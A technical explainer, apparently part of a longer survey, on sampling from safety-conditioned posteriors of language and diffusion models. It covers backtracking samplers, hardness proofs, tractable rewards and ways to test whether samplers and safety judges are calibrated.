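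With a real diffusion model, each sample takes many network evaluations. For the black-hole images, Geyfman and colleagues used 512 finished images per step and up to 50 denoising steps for each, so a single step of generating the picture took as many as 25,600 evaluations. DPS needs one evaluation and a backward pass per step. The extra computation brought the reconstructions only slightly closer to the true images, and the evidence that the method is calibrated comes from the small problems. Models that can finish an image in one evaluation would reduce the number of evaluations about fiftyfold. Geyfman and colleagues cite Potaptchik and colleagues (2026), who are training few-step models for this purpose.

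### A sampler that can erase tokens

SMC corrects its mistakes by keeping many texts at once. VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, works on a single text and corrects mistakes by deleting tokens. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it makes one of these moves from the current prefix s, with probability proportional to the weight:

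- delete the last token, with weight ĥ(s);
- add a token, with weight p(token | s) · ĥ(s + token).

The weights for adding a token are the same as in the ordinary token-by-token rule, and the only change is that the sampler can also delete the last token. If ĥ drops after a bad token, every continuation also has a low weight, but one deletion returns the sampler to the earlier prefix, where there are better alternatives.

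The walk has a stationary distribution proportional to p(s) · (ĥ(s) + N(s)), where p(s) is the probability that the base model's text begins with s, and ĥ(s) + N(s) is the total weight of the moves available at s. Under this distribution, the walk moves from s to s + token at a rate proportional to p(s) · p(token | s) · ĥ(s + token), and moves back at a rate proportional to p(s + token) · ĥ(s + token). These rates are equal because p(s + token) = p(s) · p(token | s), so the two flows cancel and the distribution stays the same.

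A finished text has no tokens left to add, so its bracket contains only ĥ, which is now the judge's actual rating. The walk therefore visits finished texts in proportion to prior times likelihood, and errors in the earlier estimates do not affect these proportions. In the three-answer example with the estimate of 0.5 for "Sure", 15 percent of the finished texts visited in a long walk are refusals, which is the correct share.

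The estimates do affect how long the walk has to be. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if ĥ is correct to within a factor of 1 + ε for every prefix, a walk over texts of H tokens needs about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimates that are off by a factor of two can therefore make the walk 16 times longer. The walk may also stop at an unfinished text and have to run again, which raises the total to about H³ steps. A modified version brings this back to H². For 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. Rejection sampling can need far more, since the number of drafts can grow exponentially with length.

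A network trained on examples is unlikely to be accurate for every prefix. Another theorem covers estimates that are accurate only on average over the posterior, and it doesn't require the judge's exact final rating. But its guarantee is much weaker. For 100 tokens, an average error of 10 percent and a failure rate of 10 percent, VGB could still produce a typical safe text 58,000 times less often than the posterior would. The number of steps also grows with the fifth power of the length.

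In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished text to save time, and they acknowledge that this can bias the output. In the three-answer example, if every answer takes two tokens, stopping early gives 17 percent refusals, compared with 18 percent under the token-by-token rule and the correct 15 percent.

Even so, VGB did better than the token-by-token rule on most tests. On strings of the letters a, b and c, where c is forbidden, its output was closer to the posterior, and the advantage grew with string length. On nested brackets, none of the tested methods that choose among up to 32 candidate blocks of tokens gave both more correct strings and more variety than VGB.

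The results for a real language model with half a billion parameters were mixed. The model wrote test cases for a Python function, and Rohatgi and colleagues compared the properties of valid test cases with those under the posterior. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70, compared with 92 for the token-by-token rule, a gap of about two standard errors. VGB was slightly worse on the types of object in the test cases and produced about the same number of distinct outputs. When the model had to write sentences without the letter "e", VGB's were more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini. That test used a fixed guess at how often the base model would write an "e" instead of a trained network. Rohatgi and colleagues say these gains mostly required more computation.

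### Problems that no sampler can solve quickly

SMC and Calibrated Bayesian Guidance approach the posterior as the number of samples grows, but that guarantee doesn't bound how many samples are needed. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some problems no practical number is enough. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is the most basic assumption of cryptography. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given output f(s).

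A program can easily generate pictures whose left half shows a random string of bits s and whose right half shows f(s), where f is a one-way function. It chooses s first and then computes f(s). But completing a picture from its right half requires finding an s that fits. A fast posterior sampler would therefore invert f quickly, which is impossible if f is one-way.

The proof must also show that a diffusion model can represent these pictures, since otherwise the difficulty might lie in the prior. Gupta and colleagues encode each bit of f(s) in the fine detail of a number. The number is a multiple of some small spacing if the bit has one value and falls halfway between multiples if it has the other. High noise erases this detail, which makes the score simple. At low noise, a network can read s from the left half of the picture and compute f(s). A network of reasonable size can therefore approximate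 the score well at every noise level, and unconditional sampling is fast.

The result holds even for a sampler that may be wrong in a tenth of cases. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, as cryptographers suspect, sampling time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Rejection sampling is then close to the best possible method for such problems. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that SMC would need exponentially many samples.

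Very simple rewards can also be hard. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) consider rank-one negative quadratic rewards, which depend on a single weighted sum of an output's coordinates and fall with the square of that sum. They reduce a classic puzzle to this case: can a list of whole numbers be split into two groups with the same total? For 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the answer is yes, since 3 + 1 = 2 + 1 + 1. For long lists of very large numbers, no known algorithm is fast.

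The base model in their proof gives each of the d numbers a random plus or minus sign, so it is easy to sample from. The reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the signed total. A perfect split has a total of zero, so its reward is zero. Any other choice of signs has a total of at least 1 in size, so its weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are at most 2^d such choices, and together they weigh less than 1/200 as much as one perfect split. If a perfect split exists, a posterior sampler will therefore almost always return one. A fast sampler would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible even with randomness.

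The proof relies on rewards with exponentially large coefficients, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the reward. Moitra and colleagues doubt that such an algorithm exists.

### When sampling is tractable

If the reward is linear, a sum of the coordinates with fixed weights v, the sampler needs no approximation at all. At noise level σ, with the picture scaled by √(1 − σ²), the score of the steered distribution at x is

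v/√(1 − σ²) + (score of the base model at x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²))

Each step takes one evaluation of the network at a shifted point. Moitra and colleagues say earlier work seems to have overlooked this simple fact. They use it to handle positive quadratic rewards that depend on only a few directions.

Their later paper, which compares KL with Wasserstein steering, extends this to any convex reward that depends on k weighted sums of the coordinates. A convex reward curves upwards, so a set of linear rewards can approximate it from above. The sampler draws from a mixture of these linear tilts and corrects the difference by rejection sampling. It needs at most (1 + 4LR)^k linear pieces, where L is the reward's steepness and R is the range of the sums. If LR is 5, the bound is 21 pieces for one sum but about 4 million for five. For concave rewards, which curve downwards, Moitra and colleagues get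 an efficient method only by changing the target to the Wasserstein version, which moves outputs instead of reweighting them.

Safety likelihoods mostly fall outside the convex case. A typical classifier computes a number z from the image and outputs σ(z), where σ is now the logistic function, as the probability of safety. The logarithm of σ(z) would be concave even if z were a linear function of the image, and in a neural network z isn't linear. The positive results also assume that the diffusion model's score is exact, and both papers leave open the effect of score errors.

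### What hardness means for safety conditions

In the hard problems, almost no output of the base model meets the condition, and an unfinished output gives no usable hint about whether the finished one will. Many safety conditions are met more often than that. When half of a model's answers pass, rejection sampling takes two drafts on average, however complicated the judge is. If the judge never gives a rating below 0.01, rejection sampling needs at most 100 drafts on average for any prompt.

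Hostile prompts can make safe outputs very rare, but the opening of a text often still indicates how it will continue. For example, a model that starts to refuse usually goes on refusing. Twisted SMC found rare toxic stories efficiently because a network could learn such signs. Gupta and colleagues point out that people use approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results, and that explaining this would require assumptions about real data. Nobody has yet identified assumptions that clearly hold for safety judgements, so the theory doesn't show that sampling is easy for them either.

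Even an exact sampler reproduces its judge's errors. With the faulty judge from the household-cleaner example, more computation brings the share of toxic-gas instructions closer to 6.5 percent instead of the correct 0.3 percent.

On hostile prompts, a more efficient sampler can make a faulty judge more dangerous. Suppose one draft in 10,000 passes, and half of the passing drafts are harmful texts that the judge misclassified. A service that tries 100 drafts and gives a stock refusal if none passes will refuse about 99 percent of the time and return a harmful text about once in 200 requests. A well-trained SMC sampler would find a passing text nearly every time, and half of those texts would be harmful.

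## Testing whether samples follow the posterior

In the three-answer example, answers drawn from the exact posterior get an average safety rating of 0.74. A model that always refuses gets a perfect 1.0, so a sampler can score higher than the posterior without following it. A matching average is also weak evidence that samples follow the posterior. A model that gives the full answer 53 percent of the time and refuses otherwise also averages 0.74, but it never gives the partial answer, which has a posterior probability of 40 percent.

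The share of unsafe answers in the samples should match the posterior's, which is 26 percent in this example. A lower share indicates a sampling error just as a higher one does. The mix of safe answers should also match the posterior's, with 49 percent partial answers, 30 percent full answers and 20 percent refusals. Checking for rare kinds of answer requires large samples. If one kind should appear once in 1,000 answers, a developer has to collect about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

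These comparisons require some knowledge of the posterior. If many drafts pass, rejection sampling gives exact samples from it, which the developer can compare with the steered ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate the KL divergence between the steered distribution and the posterior.

### Bounding the normalising constant from both sides

Let p be the base model, L the likelihood, p* the posterior and q the steered model. The two KL divergences are

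KL(q ‖ p*) = (average over q of log[q(x) / (p(x) · L(x))]) + log Z

KL(p* ‖ q) = (average over p* of log[p(x) · L(x) / q(x)]) − log Z

A program can estimate both averages from samples if it can compute the probability q(x) of a text. The only remaining unknown is log Z, so upper and lower bounds on log Z give upper and lower bounds on each divergence.

The lower bound is the expected logarithm of the average importance weight of K texts drawn from q. The average itself equals Z in expectation, but its expected logarithm is at most log Z because the logarithm curves downwards. The upper bound is calculated the same way, except that an exact sample from the posterior replaces one of the K texts. Such samples tend to have higher weights, and the expected logarithm is then at least log Z.

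For the three answers, with the base model as q, log Z is −0.400 and the bounds close in on it quickly:

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.447 | −0.353 |
| 2 | −0.425 | −0.376 |
| 10 | −0.405 | −0.396 |

The gap between the bounds also measures the quality of importance sampling with K drafts. The probability that such a sampler returns a given text is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible set of K drafts. But Zhao and colleagues show that the gap is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences between the sampler and the posterior in both directions. With two drafts, the gap is 0.049 and the true sum is 0.027. The same reasoning applies to sequential Monte Carlo, where the program keeps at least one copy of the exact sample at every resampling step.

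The exact sample is essential because a sampler's own samples can't show that it has lost part of the posterior. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two groups of answers, and q matches it perfectly within the first group but produces the second only once in a million samples. Nearly every weight is then Z/2. The lower bound settles at log Z − 0.69, and anyone who takes it for log Z will calculate a reverse KL divergence of about 0 instead of 0.69. Replacing the exact sample with one from q gives the same wrong value for the upper bound, so the two bounds appear to agree.

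An exact sample falls in the second group half the time, and its weight is then 500,000 times Z. With K = 1,000, this lifts the upper bound to about log Z + 2.8, which exposes the problem. The test needs at least one exact sample, but one may not be enough, because it could fall in the first group and leave the problem hidden. For their main comparison of samplers, Zhao and colleagues averaged over 20 runs, each with a different randomly chosen exact sample.

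Zhao and colleagues needed several hours to collect 2,000 exact samples for one of their tasks. When they raised the likelihood to the tenth power, they had no exact samples, so they could not compute the upper bound. Rejection sampling still works in that case in principle, but it would accept a draft rated 0.1 only once in 10 billion attempts.

### What the bounds revealed about dropped modes

Zhao and colleagues compared training methods on three tasks. In the first, a small model trained on children's stories wrote 20 tokens, and the likelihood was a classifier's probability that the text was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the likelihood was the probability of a one-star review. In the third, the story model filled in 15 tokens before a given 10-token ending.

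The table shows three of the six methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimises reverse KL here. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises forward KL. Contrastive twist learning, Zhao and colleagues' own method, also uses forward KL. Each cell gives the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p*), then the forward divergence, KL(p* ‖ q).

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in |
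|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse divergence of all six methods but a higher forward divergence than the other two in the table. This pattern is expected from a method that drops modes, because reverse divergence penalises omissions only lightly. A developer who measured only reverse divergence would have chosen PPO.

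The difference is much larger on the filling-in task. A forward divergence of 14.1 means that PPO makes a typical text from the posterior about 1.3 million times less likely than the posterior does (as a geometric mean), compared with about 130 times for DPG. Yet PPO's reverse divergence is lower than that of contrastive twist learning. On the reviews, however, contrastive twist learning did best in both directions, and PPO's results varied a lot between runs.

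On a given task, an error in the estimate of log Z would shift all methods' reverse divergences equally, and all their forward divergences equally, so it can't change the rankings. But the comparison has weaknesses. All methods saw the same number of samples, but PPO made four updates on each batch, and Zhao and colleagues did not tune that number. The models were also small and the texts very short.

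The calculation behind a KL divergence can identify the missing answers, though the divergence alone doesn't. The exact samples with the highest values of p(x) · L(x) / q(x) are the ones that the steered model most underproduces, and a developer can read them.

### Checking ranks against known answers

Statisticians often have to test a sampler without any exact posterior to compare it with. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a check that creates its own known answers:

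1. Draw an answer from the prior.
2. Simulate an observation from that answer.
3. Give the sampler only the observation, and draw L samples from its posterior.
4. Choose some numerical quantity, and count how many of the L samples have a lower value than the known answer. This count is the known answer's rank.
5. Repeat many times with new answers and plot the ranks.

The known answer is an exact draw from the posterior given the observation. If the sampler is correct, the L samples are too, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. Zhao and colleagues used the same fact to get an exact sample for the filling-in task. They had the base model write 25 tokens, then treated the last ten as the observation and the first 15 as the sample.

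The shape of the plot helps diagnose errors. If the sampler's distributions are too narrow, the known answer falls outside the range of the samples too often, and the ranks pile up at both ends. With nine samples, the known answer should be the lowest or highest of the ten values 20 percent of the time. If the posterior is normal and the sampler's standard deviation is half what it should be, this happens nearly half the time. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and samples that are too low on average push the ranks up.

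A sampler can still pass while ignoring the observation. If it always draws from the prior, the known answer and the samples have the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that this weakness comes from the choice of the quantity being ranked. With quantities that depend on the observation as well as the answer, the check can in principle detect any error. They recommend the likelihood as especially useful. They also break ties at random, which extends the check to discrete outputs such as text.

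### The judge's verdict as the observation

In safety steering, the judge's verdict would be the observation. The base model writes an answer, and the program declares it safe with probability L(x). The steered model conditions only on "safe", so the program must discard every answer not declared safe. The remaining answers are exactly what rejection sampling would return. Modrák and colleagues note that when only one observation is possible, the check reduces to comparing two distributions directly.

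The check is still useful across many prompts because it needs only one exact sample for each. But the prompt is then part of the observation, so a sampler can again pass while ignoring the prompt. Suppose 5 percent of posterior samples are refusals for harmless prompts and 65 percent for hostile ones, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A sampler that refuses 35 percent of the time on every prompt will pass a rank test on whether an answer is a refusal. Plotting the ranks separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the error.

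Text also has no natural numerical order, so the developer has to choose a quantity to rank answers by, such as length, the judge's rating or a topic classifier's score. If the sampler has lost one kind of answer, the test will miss it unless a chosen quantity separates that kind from the others. The L samples must also be independent. Talts and colleagues show that correlated samples create spikes at both ends of the plot even when the sampler is otherwise correct. With SMC, each answer would therefore have to come from a separate run.

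The test's most serious gap is that it can exclude most hostile prompts. If one draft in 10,000 passes and the developer gives up after 1,000 drafts, about 90 percent of such prompts drop out. The remaining ranks may be uniform because they come from the easy prompts. The two-sided bounds have the same gap because they also need exact samples.

### Problems with known posteriors

Researchers can avoid searching for exact samples by testing samplers on problems where they already know the posterior, as in the two-cloud experiment that exposed the bias of DPS. On larger problems, they use a slow but reliable method to generate posterior samples for reference.

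In *PosteriorBench*, Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built such references for four physics problems and tested eight methods. In one problem, the task is to infer a material's internal structure from low-resolution measurements of light. A neural network that produces varied answers by randomly switching off some of its units estimated the posterior mean slightly better than a guided diffusion sampler, with an error of 15.5 percent compared with 16.1 percent. But its error in the standard deviation was 85 percent, compared with 29 percent for the diffusion sampler, and its individual samples were visibly too smooth.

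Even the best method for inferring how easily fluid flows through porous rock had an error of 6 percent in the mean but 41 percent in the standard deviation, and it mostly underestimated the spread. When Yao and colleagues trained a diffusion prior on a wider range of examples for another problem, the distance between individual samples and a single reference answer fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but a measure of the mismatch between whole distributions rose from 0.27 to 0.37. They also found that different guidance strengths gave the best mean and the best spread, so tuning a single strength could not correct both.

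Reference samples have errors too, which limit how accurate a test can show a sampler to be. *posteriordb* (2024), a collection of test problems for Bayesian software, requires at least 10,000 draws for a reference posterior. For problems solved by rejection sampling, Yao and colleagues kept 100 weighted samples to save computation. If a kind of answer makes up 1 percent of a posterior, 100 independent draws will miss it 37 percent of the time, so a reference of that size can't reliably test for rare modes.

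Solved problems are also simpler than real ones. Arruda and colleagues point out that a widely used suite of ten test problems has observations with at most 100 dimensions. Zach and colleagues criticise tests whose priors are mixtures of a few normal distributions, because extreme values are much rarer in these than in real images and financial data, which can make samplers look better than they are. They use signals with large random jumps instead. In safety tests, priors with few extreme values leave out the rare, extreme outputs that matter most. A typical test also replaces the safety judge with a short formula that nobody is trying to fool. Failure on a solved problem therefore proves that a method can go wrong, but success doesn't show that it will work with a large model and a neural judge.

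### When the judge is wrong

None of these tests checks the likelihood. With the faulty judge from the household-cleaner example, the toxic-gas instructions make up 6.5 percent of the posterior instead of 0.3 percent. An exact sampler for this faulty posterior would pass with a KL divergence of zero and uniform ranks, while a sampler that returned the instructions at the correct rate would fail both tests. The bounds would converge to a Z of 0.77, although the correct value is 0.722. Solved problems can't reveal a faulty judge because their likelihood is correct by construction, but researchers could add an error deliberately to measure its effect.

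The rank check can detect a faulty judge if human reviewers supply the verdicts in the second step while the sampler keeps using the judge. The known answers then follow the reviewers' posterior. For prompts like this one, about 3 in 1,000 known answers would contain the gas instructions, compared with about 65 in 1,000 steered answers. The developer would need a test quantity that picks out such instructions. Modrák and colleagues warn that a failed check doesn't show which component is at fault.

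Reviewers can separate the judge's errors from the sampler's by labelling exact samples from the judge's posterior, because these samples contain no sampler error. In this example, 17 percent of the exact samples are unsafe according to the judge's ratings, but reviewers would find 20 percent. Labelling only the steered answers could miss the judge's error, because a sampler that returned only general advice would hide it.
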